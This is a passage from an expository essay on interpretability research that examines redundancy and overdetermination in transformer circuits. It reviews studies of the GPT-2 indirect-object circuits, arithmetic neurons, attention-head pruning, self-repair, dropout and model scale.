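The overlap between runs also depends on the values that removed edges carry. A third method removes edges one at a time, and its results depend on the arbitrary order in which it visits the heads of a layer. When removed edges carried values from another prompt, 29% of the edges found in at least one run appeared in every run. When they carried zero (zero ablation), 4% did, and the subgraphs were about six times as large. The extremely low overlaps therefore depend partly on zero ablation, though 29% is still far from a unique circuit.

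### Collisions and margins

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect several circuits for one task. Suppose that each edge adds a fixed amount to each of the model's scores, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. The argument then has four steps:

1. Count the possible circuits. If a circuit keeps *s* of *E* edges, there are *E*! / (*s*! × (*E* − *s*)!) of them.
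2. Divide the range of possible effects into boxes of width *δ*. If no edge changes a score by more than *B*, and the test involves *D* scores in total, the number of boxes is at most (⌈2*sB*/*δ*⌉ + 1)ᴰ, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
3. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must land in the same box, so their scores differ by at most *δ*. If there are enough circuits per box, some pair in one box must also have few edges in common.
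4. Compare a circuit's scores with the full model's. If every score is within half the margin, the answer is the same, because the winner's loss and the rival's gain together are less than the margin.

The theorem applies to overdetermination because a circuit can be quite inaccurate and still give the right answer when the margin is large. Outputs with much more support than they need can therefore have many different explanations.

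But a collision guarantees only that two circuits agree with each other, not that either agrees with the full model. In the running example, two sets of 100 components both give B and have exactly the same total, with no members in common. Chen and colleagues therefore have to assume that their colliding circuits are also close to the full model.

The counting condition is also hard to meet. The proof counts one removable edge for each head and each MLP, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and about 9 × 10⁴⁶ possible circuits. With 200 test prompts and one score for each, the formula gives at least 2²⁰⁰ boxes (1.6 × 10⁶⁰). There are then more boxes than circuits, so the theorem does not guarantee that two circuits share a box. Dividing the model into more edges increases the number of circuits, but using more prompts or scores increases the number of boxes. The theorem describes how interchangeable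 circuits could arise, but the argument that they do in GPT-2 depends on the experiments.

### The three-edge core

Within the 11 shared edges, Chen and colleagues found three that chose the right name 86.7% of the time alone. These edges form a single path:

- *e*₁ runs from the input to the first MLP.
- *e*₂ runs from that MLP to the value input of head 10.7, which supplies the information that the head copies.
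- *e*₃ runs from head 10.7 to the output.

They then removed these edges from the otherwise intact model, in every combination:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| *e*₁ | 99.9% |
| *e*₂ | 99.9% |
| *e*₃ | 99.8% |
| *e*₂ and *e*₃ | 31.6% |
| *e*₁ and *e*₃ | 31.4% |
| *e*₁ and *e*₂ | 31.3% |
| All three | 31.2% |

This is a small, real case of overdetermination. If the answer to a prompt survives the loss of any one of the three edges but not of any two, with the rest of the network held fixed, then no edge is a but-for cause. Under the NESS test and the older Halpern–Pearl definitions, all three edges are causes, because each becomes decisive once one of the others is missing. Under Halpern's modified definition, the causes are the three pairs of edges. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each edge responsibility 1/2, since one other change makes it decisive. The Shapley–Shubik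 index gives each edge 1/3. A proportional cause would be that at least two of the three edges were intact.

These verdicts apply to at most about 69% of the prompts. On the others, the model still gave the right name with all three edges removed, so the table gives no reason to call any of them a cause. On one or two prompts in a thousand, removing a single edge changed the answer, which makes that edge a but-for cause there.

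Chen and colleagues conclude that no edge is individually indispensable, and the table supports them. But a compact cause still exists, because two edges out of about 32,500 are together a cause of the answer under the modified definition. There may be other such pairs in the model, but finding them all would require testing about 528 million pairs.

This pattern is strange for three edges on one path. If the path mattered only as a chain, cutting any edge would break it, and a second cut would make no further difference. If the edges made separate contributions that added up, removing all three should usually do more damage than removing two. Instead, the model still works with any one edge cut, fails when any two are cut, and does no worse when all three are cut. Accuracy also falls well below 50%, so the damaged model ranks the wrong name above the right one on most prompts.

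One possible reason is that the edges also affect the output by other routes. The first MLP feeds every later layer, and head 10.7 feeds the MLP in its own layer and the components of the last layer. After *e*₃ is removed, removing *e*₂ can still change what the head sends to those components. An experimenter could test this by holding those signals fixed while removing both edges.

The zero baseline could also be responsible. Without *e*₁, the first MLP still receives the output of the first layer's heads, and *e*₂ still carries whatever the MLP produces. Much of that may be a steady level that depends little on the names but that later components rely on. Replacing each edge's activity with its average would show whether the second cut removes information or just pushes the model into an unusual state.

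The path may work differently on its own than it does inside the full model. In the three-edge subgraph, head 10.7 receives nothing that would direct its attention, so it should attend about equally to every word. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of names it attends to. John appears twice and Mary once, so the head should lower John's score more, leaving Mary's higher. This is a conjecture based on the wiring, and repeating Mary's name would test it. If it is right, the subgraph gets the answer by a crude count of names, while in the full model the same head lowers the right name's score.

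### Splitting the task

At first the three edges look indispensable as a group. Removing them from the circuits Chen and colleagues had already found reduced average accuracy to 52.3%. When they banned all three edges from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy.

They then split the prompts by the order of the names, so that the right answer is always the first name in one half and always the second in the other. For example, if "Jason and Dustin found a necklace" and Dustin then gives it to someone, the right answer is the first name, Jason. For each half separately, the search found sparse, working circuits without any of the three edges. Chen and colleagues conclude that the core seems essential only when we treat the two halves as one task.

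But splitting the task also makes it easier. If the answer is always the first name, a circuit can succeed by copying that name, without detecting which name is repeated. Copying the first name would get only half of the mixed prompts right, close to the 52.3% that circuits achieved without the core. The result doesn't establish that the model can identify the indirect object without these edges. An experimenter could check this by testing a circuit found on one half on the other half.

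### Identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if ideal data would determine its value uniquely. Méloux and colleagues (2025) similarly asked whether a fixed behaviour has a unique mechanistic explanation. They studied simple models and tasks. Chen and colleagues present their work as an extension to pretrained language models.

An explanation has to specify both what algorithm a network runs and where in the network it runs, and either question can have more than one answer. Subgraphs A and B cast doubt on whether the location is unique. The algorithm can be ambiguous even for a simple function like "exclusive or". A network could compute it as "at least one input is on, but not both", or as "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first". Both give the same output for every input, so only experiments on the intermediate steps can distinguish them.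 If a network computes both and combines the results, neither algorithm is the whole explanation.

Apart from redundancy, a task can also lack a single explanation because the network may handle different examples in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that a circuit can hide this. They mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as good as circuits found for each task alone. But the circuit found for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the one found for the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% belonged to both separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the box circuit.

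Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of content, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant about as well as that variant's own circuit. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did. Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth.

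A large circuit for a whole task may combine several smaller ones, each used on different prompts, so individual answers may have more compact causes than the task as a whole. Rai and colleagues therefore group examples by which edges matter for each one, and find a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, which can be tested by checking whether each group's circuit works on different examples.

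As with the copying circuits in the Pythia models, edge overlap only weakly predicted whether one circuit could perform another's function. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction.

### How hard it is to find a cause

Even when a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. The 200 components have 2²⁰⁰ subsets, so an exhaustive search is impossible. Whether any cleverer method could always succeed in a reasonable time is a question for complexity theory.

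A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in this class, and no method can solve every case of them quickly unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP can be solved quickly. For Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems, which are one level higher, even checking a proposed solution may require searching through a huge number of possibilities.

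*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) explains how hard it is to decide whether something is a cause. Under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, one has to find a contingency under which the outcome depends on the candidate. This problem is NP-complete if every variable has two values, such as on and off, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete otherwise. The updated definition also requires the outcome to still occur under every partial version of that contingency, which makes the problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete even when every variable has two values and the candidate is a single variable. If a cause can have several parts, one must also rule out every smaller cause, and the paper proves that this puts the problem in an even harder class.

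Almost all the difficulty in computing a component's degree of responsibility lies in deciding whether it is at least some given value. If we had a procedure for deciding this, we could halve the range of possible values each time we used it, so about eight uses would be enough for 200 components.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove similar results for networks made of layers of neurons, which every transformer also contains. Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete for one input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for all possible inputs. Finding a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output on one input is also NP-complete. These problems generally remain hard even for shallow networks or small circuits, and the paper rules out several kinds of guaranteed approximation.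 Counting the sufficient circuits is also intractable, so we should not expect an efficient general method for counting an output's rival explanations.

These worst-case results show that no method can be both fast and correct on every network, if the usual assumptions of complexity theory hold. A particular trained network may still be an easy case. In a purely additive network, for example, greedy search quickly finds the smallest cause. The hard cases involve interactions between components.

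The hardness of finding short explanations also doesn't imply that none exist. It even fits poorly with the claim that they are abundant, because a search is more likely to find one when there are many. In the running example, every set of 121 components is sufficient, so a search for a sufficient set of that size cannot fail. Finding a sufficient circuit is much harder when only one exists.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, possibly including redundancy, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also describe ways around the worst case. Researchers can translate NP-complete problems into logic puzzles for which good solvers already exist, or settle for a quasi-minimal circuit, in which only one component has to be essential.

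Such a circuit is quick to find for a single input. If the full network gives the answer and the empty one does not, then removing components one at a time, in any order, must reach a point where removing one more changes the result. A binary search finds such a point in about eight steps for 200 components. The circuit just before the change is sufficient, and the next component to be removed is essential to it, but its other components may be useless. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that common search methods often find circuits of roughly this kind, which would explain why the results contain superfluous parts and vary from one search to the next.

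They also formalise the question of whether an output survives the loss of any *k* components from a chosen group. Answering it is intractable in general but feasible if the group is small. The three-edge table, for example, covers all eight combinations. Testing every combination would take about a million runs for 20 components and 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ for 200. But if an experimenter knew that the 200 components were interchangeable, 201 runs would be enough, one for each number of components removed, from 0 to 200.

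## How many components does an output really rest on?

A *removal curve* shows the result of removing 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to all 200 components of the running example. Its shape depends on whether the support comes from a few strong components, many weak ones, or a strong core plus many weak ones. This distribution affects which view of the cause looks attractive. For example, a small circuit explains an output well if four components supply nearly all its support, but badly if all 200 supply it equally.

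### Removal curves

The simplest measurement is to ablate each component alone and rank the components by how much the score falls. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that such rankings assume removing a component has the same effect whichever other components are present, which is false for redundant components.

Cumulative removal gives more information. Removing the strongest components first shows how few must be removed to change the output, and removing the weakest first shows how many can be removed before it changes. Removing components at random shows how much damage in general affects the output. Experimenters also keep only the top *k* components and measure what share of the score they recover. This is equivalent to removing the weakest first, since both leave the strongest components in place.

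The table compares three invented networks. In each, the components add a total of 200 units towards A, the baseline is 0, and B has a fixed score of 120.5. The "core and tail" network is the one used earlier, with ten large components and a hundred small ones.

| | Many weak | Core and tail | Few strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 200 adding 1 | 10 adding 10, 100 adding 1 | 4 adding 49, 100 adding 0.04 |
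| Score lost with the strongest one | 0.5% | 5% | 24.5% |
| Removals until B wins, strongest first | 80 | 8 | 2 |
| Removals until B wins, random order (average) | 80 | about 45 | 42 |
| Removals until B wins, weakest first | 80 | 80 | 102 |
| Share of the score from the top 4 | 2% | 20% | 98% |
| Share of the score from the top 50 | 25% | 70% | 99% |

On average, removing components at random hardly distinguishes these networks. Each stops outputting A after about 40% of its components are removed, because A can lose about 40% of its support before the output changes. They differ more in the gap between strongest-first and weakest-first removal.

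All three networks also still output A when any one component is removed, so an answer can be overdetermined even when a few strong components produce it.

Averaging over prompts can make an output seem to depend on more components than it does. Suppose the answer to each of 40 prompts depends equally on five components that no other answer uses. On average, each of the 200 components then supplies 0.5% of the score, the same as in the "many weak" network.

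### Arithmetic by many simple rules

Some language models do arithmetic by combining small contributions from many neurons. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied problems such as 226 − 68 in Llama3-8B and three other models. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring information about the two numbers and the operation to the last position. MLP neurons in the second half of the network then apply simple rules, or *heuristics*. One neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers, to particular digits or to two equal operands. Each neuron adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the highest-scoring answer.

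For each of the four operations, the researchers kept the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers and set the others in those layers to their averages. These 3,200 neurons, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce correct answers, and 91% of them matched at least one heuristic. But the test doesn't measure how much the other neurons add to the right answer's lead, because its score is the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit, which is 1 whenever the right answer has the highest logit, however large its lead.

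To test whether the heuristics work together, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one heuristic to zero. Accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, so the model still answered most of them correctly. They give two reasons. One is redundancy, since other heuristics still supported the answer. The other is that some neurons fail to respond to problems their heuristic should cover, so removing them would have made no difference.

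In the other experiment, the researchers chose neurons separately for each problem, according to which heuristics applied to it. Removing these neurons reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for heuristics that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. Although these accuracies are averages, the result is good evidence that the heuristics' contributions add up within individual answers. It doesn't establish how much support any one answer could lose without changing.

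The number of neurons that support an answer also matters less than their total contribution. Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons added slightly less to the right answer's score.

### A core within the arithmetic neurons

Later studies suggest that these neurons are far from equally important. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models the same problems written as equations, Python code and word problems. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and compared the lists. The lists overlapped most at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less as they grew longer. This fits a core of neurons that work in every format, followed by lower-ranked neurons that depend on the format.

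They also took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. A small group of neurons can therefore control the answer, though the other neurons may normally contribute too.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found even more concentration in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. To work out which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 to February. The researchers traced this addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. The model uses the same neurons to add in problems about months, weekdays and hours, and in ordinary sums.

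The 28 neurons form groups that track the sum in cycles of different lengths, such as 2, 5 and 10. A cycle of 2 determines whether the sum is odd or even, and a cycle of 10 determines its last digit. Because the groups supply different information, they seem more complementary than redundant. The answers also depend on earlier layers, which supply the two numbers, and later layers, which convert the sum into a month. Like the study of formats, this study measured averages over many problems.

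### Several sources for one fact

Factual recall can also combine several weak sources of support. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8B completes sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They found four mechanisms that raise the score of "Italy":

- *Subject heads* attend to "Colosseum" and promote facts about it, such as Italy and Rome, whether or not they answer the question.
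- *Relation heads* attend to "country" and promote many countries.
- *Mixed heads* attend to both and do both jobs.
- *MLPs* promote many countries.

To measure these effects, the researchers calculated how much each component adds directly to a word's score, as in terms like *w*·*c*₁ in the formula for the margin. They also split each head's contribution by the words in the prompt it came from.

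Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism *additive* if several components independently support the right answer, do so in different ways, and succeed together even if each is too weak alone. They exclude identical copies that only increase the model's confidence. Their toy example is a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. It adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and always subtracts 1.5. For 12, the total is 0.5, so the answer is yes. Removing either contribution makes the total −0.5, so both are but-for causes and neither is redundant.

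The study likewise shows that components' contributions add together for real facts, but it does not test whether the components are redundant. The researchers measured contributions on individual prompts and averaged many of them by type of question, but they never removed progressively more components to see when the answer changed. The right answer was usually the highest-scoring token, but they included some prompts where it was only among the top ten.

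The Colosseum example also shows that the components an answer depends on vary with the alternative it is compared to. Relation heads promote Italy and Spain to a similar extent, so they do little to rank Italy above Spain, but they help rank it above Rome. Subject heads promote both Italy and Rome, and they help rank Italy above Spain. Removing the relation heads could therefore leave Italy well ahead of Spain but behind Rome. Similarly, the neuron for results between 150 and 180 helps rank 158 above 300 but not above 157. Chughtai and colleagues make a related criticism of the work on indirect objects in GPT-2 small. That work compares only "Mary" with "John", so it leaves out whatever makes the model produce a name at all.

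### Pruning attention heads

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig removed attention heads from a model that translates English into French. When they removed the 96 heads in its encoder, which processes the English sentence, one at a time, only eight removals made a statistically significant difference, and four of those improved the translations. In most layers, one head was enough if the other layers stayed intact. But leaving only one head in the last layer that connects the two languages reduced the model's BLEU score, which measures similarity to human translations, from about 36 to 22.5.

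They then removed heads from the whole network, starting with those they estimated to be least important. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads without noticeable harm, and BERT, tested on whether one sentence follows from another, could lose 40%. Performance fell sharply after that, so the models could not lose most of their heads at once, even though most could be removed individually.

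This looks more like the "many weak" network, which loses A after 40% of its components are removed in this order, than the "few strong" network, which loses it after 98%. However, Michel and colleagues measured average performance over whole test sets, so their results don't show redundancy in any particular translation. Some heads may be essential for a few sentences and unnecessary for the rest.

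In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian translation model and lost only 0.15 BLEU. The last heads removed had recognisable functions, such as attending to neighbouring words or linking verbs to their objects. But the researchers kept training the encoder while removing heads, so the remaining ones could learn to compensate. The study therefore shows that a network with ten encoder heads can do the task well, but it doesn't show that the original network's translations depended on only ten.

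*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a theoretical study, found something similar in a simplified model of attention. With suitable forms of attention, the model needed only about one head per hidden feature. The test rescaled the output after each removal of heads, which also helps the remaining heads compensate.

Some neurons are redundant individually but essential as a group. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) found that masking any one of a set of critical neurons had little effect on language models. As more were masked, performance stayed almost normal and then suddenly collapsed. Every kind of task tested failed at once, so these neurons probably support the model's general operation. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many components favour one answer over another.

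### Sparse neuron circuits

The strongest evidence for compact circuits at the level of neurons comes from Arora and colleagues, whose 200-neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement reproduced nearly all of the average margin. They also examined individual answers, such as when Llama 3.1 8B Instruct named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons for that answer, and the researchers sorted 23 of them with especially clear meanings into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital".

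For five of the six groups, changing the group's strength altered the model's top answer. On most of a set of 50 similar questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron to between zero and twice its normal activity made the model name the state instead of its capital. If setting the neuron to zero changes the answer to a given question, the neuron is a but-for cause of that answer.

The selection method could miss many neurons with small contributions, though, because it kept a neuron only if its estimated contribution was at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five leading tokens. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The Texas example shows that a few neurons can have large effects on one answer, but it does not measure how much the others contribute.

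### A map of communicating heads

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looked for groups of cooperating components without first choosing a task. Each component writes to some directions in the residual stream and reads from others. If the matrix *W* describes what one component writes and *R* what a later one reads, their coupling is

*C* = ‖*RW*‖ / (‖*R*‖ × ‖*W*‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two neurons, *C* depends only on the angle between their directions. It is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. Wang calculated the couplings in GPT-2 small from its weights alone and divided its heads into communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads, which help it copy earlier text.

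To test this community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. Copying made the second block much easier to predict. He then set groups of heads to their average activity and measured how much of this improvement disappeared:

| Heads removed | Improvement lost |
|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% |
| One head that tracks the previous token | 1.9% |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% |
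| The previous-token head and the other 24 | 72.9% |
| All 30 heads | 94.7% |
| 30 random heads from the same layers (median) | 1.9% |

The random controls make it unlikely that removing any 30 heads would have caused the same loss. Wang concludes that the heads outside the main five provide redundancy.

There is clearer evidence of redundancy among those 25 heads than between them and the main five. Removing the previous-token head and the other 24 together has an effect of 72.9%, although their separate effects add up to only 15.4%. They may be able to replace one another as sources of information for the induction heads. By contrast, the separate effects of the five and the 25 add up to 133.7%, more than the effect of removing all 30. We would expect this if the two groups worked in sequence, since removing either would stop much of the same copying.

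GPT-2 medium gives clearer evidence that the main induction heads are dispensable. Removing its top five reduced the improvement by only 4.7%, while removing their whole community of 47 heads reduced it by 93.4%. Removing random sets of the same size reduced it by about 2%. The controls were less convincing in some other models. In Pythia-2.8B, the community had 443 heads, and removing random sets from the same layers reduced the improvement by 90.5%, though about half of the heads in those sets came from the community.

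Wang also found a long tail of neurons. He ranked neurons in GPT-2 small by how strongly they were coupled to the five induction heads. Removing the top 100 reduced the improvement by 0.6%, removing the top 300 by 3.4%, and removing the top 1,000 by 19.5%. Removing 1,000 random neurons reduced it by 0.1%. If the neurons' effects simply added up and the ranking matched their actual contributions, each further hundred removed should reduce the improvement by no more than the previous hundred. The reduction per hundred rose instead, so either the neurons compensate for one another or coupling is a poor guide to how much each contributes. All these results are averages over 32 prompts of random tokens.

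### Testing a single output

Taken together, the experiments fit a strong core with a long tail better than 200 equal contributors. But most of them measure averages, and none follows the margin of one output through a complete series of removals. An experimenter could do so in five steps:

1. Choose one prompt and a baseline, and record the answer's lead over every other token, since removals can change which rival is closest.
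2. Remove the strongest component, measure the effects of the remaining ones again, and repeat until the answer changes. Measuring again reveals backups that were inactive at the start.
3. Restore the network and do the same with the weakest component first.
4. Remove components in many random orders, which can reveal groups whose members look unimportant individually.
5. Repeat the experiment with later components frozen at their original activity, and then with a different baseline.

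If the first removal in step 2 changes the answer, that component is a but-for cause. Otherwise, the number of removals needed to change the answer in step 2 is an upper limit on the size of the smallest group whose loss changes it. The components left just before the answer changes in step 3 form a sufficient set. If step 2 takes a few removals and step 3 takes out nearly all the components, the output depends mainly on a few strong components. If both steps take a similar number of removals, support is spread evenly across the components. Freezing later components distinguishes support that was already present from support that appeared only after the removals.

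GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so steps 2 and 3 would each take at most 10,440 runs of the network. A model like Llama 3.1 8B has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so an experimenter would have to estimate most of the effects and measure only the largest ones exactly, as Naganna and colleagues did.

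## Does redundancy come from dropout, spare capacity or scale?

If networks have many weak contributors because of how they are trained, developers could train them differently so that their outputs have shorter explanations. If the cause is size, short explanations will become rarer as models grow, and circuits in GPT-2 small will be a poor guide to current models.

### Why dropout rewards copies

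*Dropout* switches off a random part of a network's activity at each training step. It is an obvious possible cause of redundancy, because training with dropout amounts to repeatedly ablating the network and penalising the resulting errors.

A simple model shows why this favours spreading a signal. Suppose *n* components each supply an equal part of a signal of size *s*. Each stays on with probability *p*, independently of the others, and we divide the surviving total by *p* to keep its average at *s*. The number of survivors has variance *np*(1 − *p*), and each survivor adds *s*/(*np*), so

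variance of the signal = (*s*/*np*)² × *np*(1 − *p*) = *s*²(1 − *p*) / (*np*)

The variance falls as 1/*n*. If *p* is 0.9, the signal typically varies by 33% when one component carries all of it, but by only 2.4% when 200 components share it equally. Under a squared-error penalty, this variance adds to the average loss, so training favours more copies with equal contributions. For contributions *c*₁ to *cₙ*, the variance is (1 − *p*)/*p* times the sum of their squares, which is smallest for a given total when they are all the same.

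In the running example, if a single component supplied all 200 units, A would lose on one training step in ten. With 200 components worth one unit each, A would lose only if fewer than 109 survived dropout, which has a probability below 10⁻³⁶.

The benefit of each added copy shrinks quickly. A second copy halves the variance, but a 200th reduces it by only 0.5%. The argument applies only to parts that dropout removes independently. If dropout removes individual numbers from a layer's output, it favors spreading a signal over those numbers, not over attention heads.

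Redundant copies also use up a network's capacity. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to tell whether each of three groups of four bits contained an odd number of 1s. They split the networks' activity into features and calculated the *effective* number of features from each one's share of the total activity. Ten equally active features count as ten, but the number falls towards one if a single feature dominates. Dropout reduced this number by up to half, most sharply in narrow networks. They suggest that each feature has to occupy several neurons to survive dropout, which leaves less room for others.

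That fits the derivation, but they observed fewer features, not more copies. Accuracy also fell, so the networks may simply have learned less. Ghorbani and Zou's image network is more direct evidence that dropout spreads contributions across components, because its top filters mattered less after training with dropout. Other training penalties can do the opposite. In Dixit and colleagues' digit classifiers, penalising large weights concentrated the contributions.

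### Redundancy without dropout

Developers of language models have largely moved away from dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces typical rates from 50% in 2012 to 10% in BERT and GPT-2, while LLaMA's developers report none. Dropout protects against overfitting, which is a small risk when training uses each text only once. In the paper's experiments with BERT and two sizes of Pythia, models pretrained without dropout performed better.

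One method for editing facts also worked slightly better on the BERT models without dropout, though a second method showed no significant difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store "multiple independent copies of facts", but they did not look for the copies.

Much of the evidence for redundancy, including the backup name movers, comes from GPT-2 small, which was trained with 10% dropout. Those heads might therefore be a product of an outdated training method. However, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in *The Hydra Effect*, using a language model with 7 billion parameters trained without any form of dropout. They gave it factual prompts and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In one example, when they ablated layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed more to the original answer's score.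 For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the answer's score by less than the layer had directly contributed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found partial compensation across several model families and sizes. Dropout is therefore not necessary for redundancy, though it may add to it. Some of the compensation came from the final rescaling. If removing a head shrinks the residual stream, the network divides by a smaller *ρ*, which increases every remaining contribution. This can make a network appear to have a spare component when it doesn't.

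### Residual connections, width and overlapping cues

Residual connections make it easier to remove a layer without changing the output much. *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that if each layer changes the residual stream only slightly, removing one leaves the next with almost the same input. It cites Llama-2-70B, which kept high accuracy on MMLU's exam questions after researchers removed 40% of its layers. This result alone doesn't show overdetermination, because the removed layers may have contributed nothing to those answers.

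Rushing and Nanda discuss another possibility, *iterative inference*, in which successive layers each refine a running prediction. A later layer would then correct part of the error left by an ablation, even if the network had never been trained with anything like an ablation.

Width can produce equal shares without dropout. Suppose many components receive the same input and the output depends only on the sum of their contributions. Each contribution then has the same effect on the loss, so gradient descent, the standard training method, changes them all by the same amount. If they start near zero, they grow together and end up almost equal, like the 200 components.

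Neurons in real networks have both input and output weights. When a contribution is the product of two equal trained weights, it grows in proportion to its current size, so a component that starts ten times as large as another stays ten times as large. Ordinary training can therefore turn small initial differences into a core of large contributions and a tail of small ones. In both cases, the signal spreads only because the network has more components than the task needs.

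Training also continues after the network gets the answer right. With two options and a margin of *m* nats, the usual loss is ln(1 + *e*⁻ᵐ), which is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. Because a larger margin still lowers the loss, training keeps adding support beyond what the answer requires. This helps explain why S might reach 200 when 121 would be enough.

Finally, redundancy can come from the training text. If two features usually occur together, both may come to promote the same words, like Mueller's neurons for geographical and political terms. On most prompts, either would then be enough. Turning off dropout would not necessarily remove this redundancy, because the overlap is in the data.

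### Smaller shares or more redundancy?

Suppose we replace the 200 components with 2,000 that add 0.1 units each. Removing one now lowers the total by a tenth as much, and each component's degree of responsibility falls from 1/80 to 1/791. But A can still lose 39.5% of its components, so the answer is no more redundant. It would be more redundant if the total rose to 300 units while A still needed 121, because A could then lose about 60% of its support.

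Comparisons between small and large models often mix up these two changes. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, compared Pythia models with 14 million and 410 million parameters. They measured how well the models' internal representations of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. Disabling attention in the heads that look back at the adjective did about 30 times more damage in the small model.

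Rivière and Trott suggest that heads in the larger model may have overlapping functions. But the larger model has 16 times as many heads as the smaller one, so dividing the same total effect equally among them would by itself make each head's effect about 16 times smaller. The remaining factor of two in the difference is weak evidence of overlap, partly because the larger model's figure is an average over layers, while the smaller model's comes from its best layer. Removing the same proportion of relevant heads from both models would be a fairer test.

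Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, come closer to separating shares from redundancy. They studied six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, on sentences about Mary and John. In each model they identified *retrieval heads*, which find the right name, then removed enough of them to take away about 0.8 logits of direct support. The last column shows how much of that loss reached the output:

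| Parameters | Heads | Retrieval heads | Original margin | Loss that reached the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 384 | 98 | 4.31 | −8% |
| 1 billion | 128 | 27 | 5.05 | −28% |
| 1.4 billion | 384 | 105 | 4.21 | −4% |
| 2.8 billion | 1,024 | 283 | 4.30 | 54% |
| 6.9 billion | 1,024 | 266 | 3.95 | 68% |
| 12 billion | 1,440 | 389 | 4.32 | 68% |

Retrieval heads make up between 21% and 28% of all heads in every model, so their number grows with the total. The margin hardly changes, so a typical retrieval head in a larger model supplies a smaller share of the support, with a similar total spread over 2,000 components instead of 200.

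Compensation, meanwhile, fell with model size. In the three smallest models, the margin even rose slightly after the damage. Much of this came from heads that normally work against the name the model is about to give, and that weaken when the retrieval heads do. These heads took away about 1.1 logits in the 410-million-parameter model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the smaller model gained more when they weakened. Its apparent robustness came more from this than from spare copies of the retrieval heads.

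The largest model did have backups. Gupta and colleagues found that one head covered 90% of the positive response to the damage in the 1-billion-parameter model, while the largest model needed 34. Holding the backups at their original activity in the largest model caused a further loss of 0.30 logits. Scale seems to have spread the backup work over more heads without making it more effective. These results cover only one task, and the damage was too small to show how much support each answer could lose.

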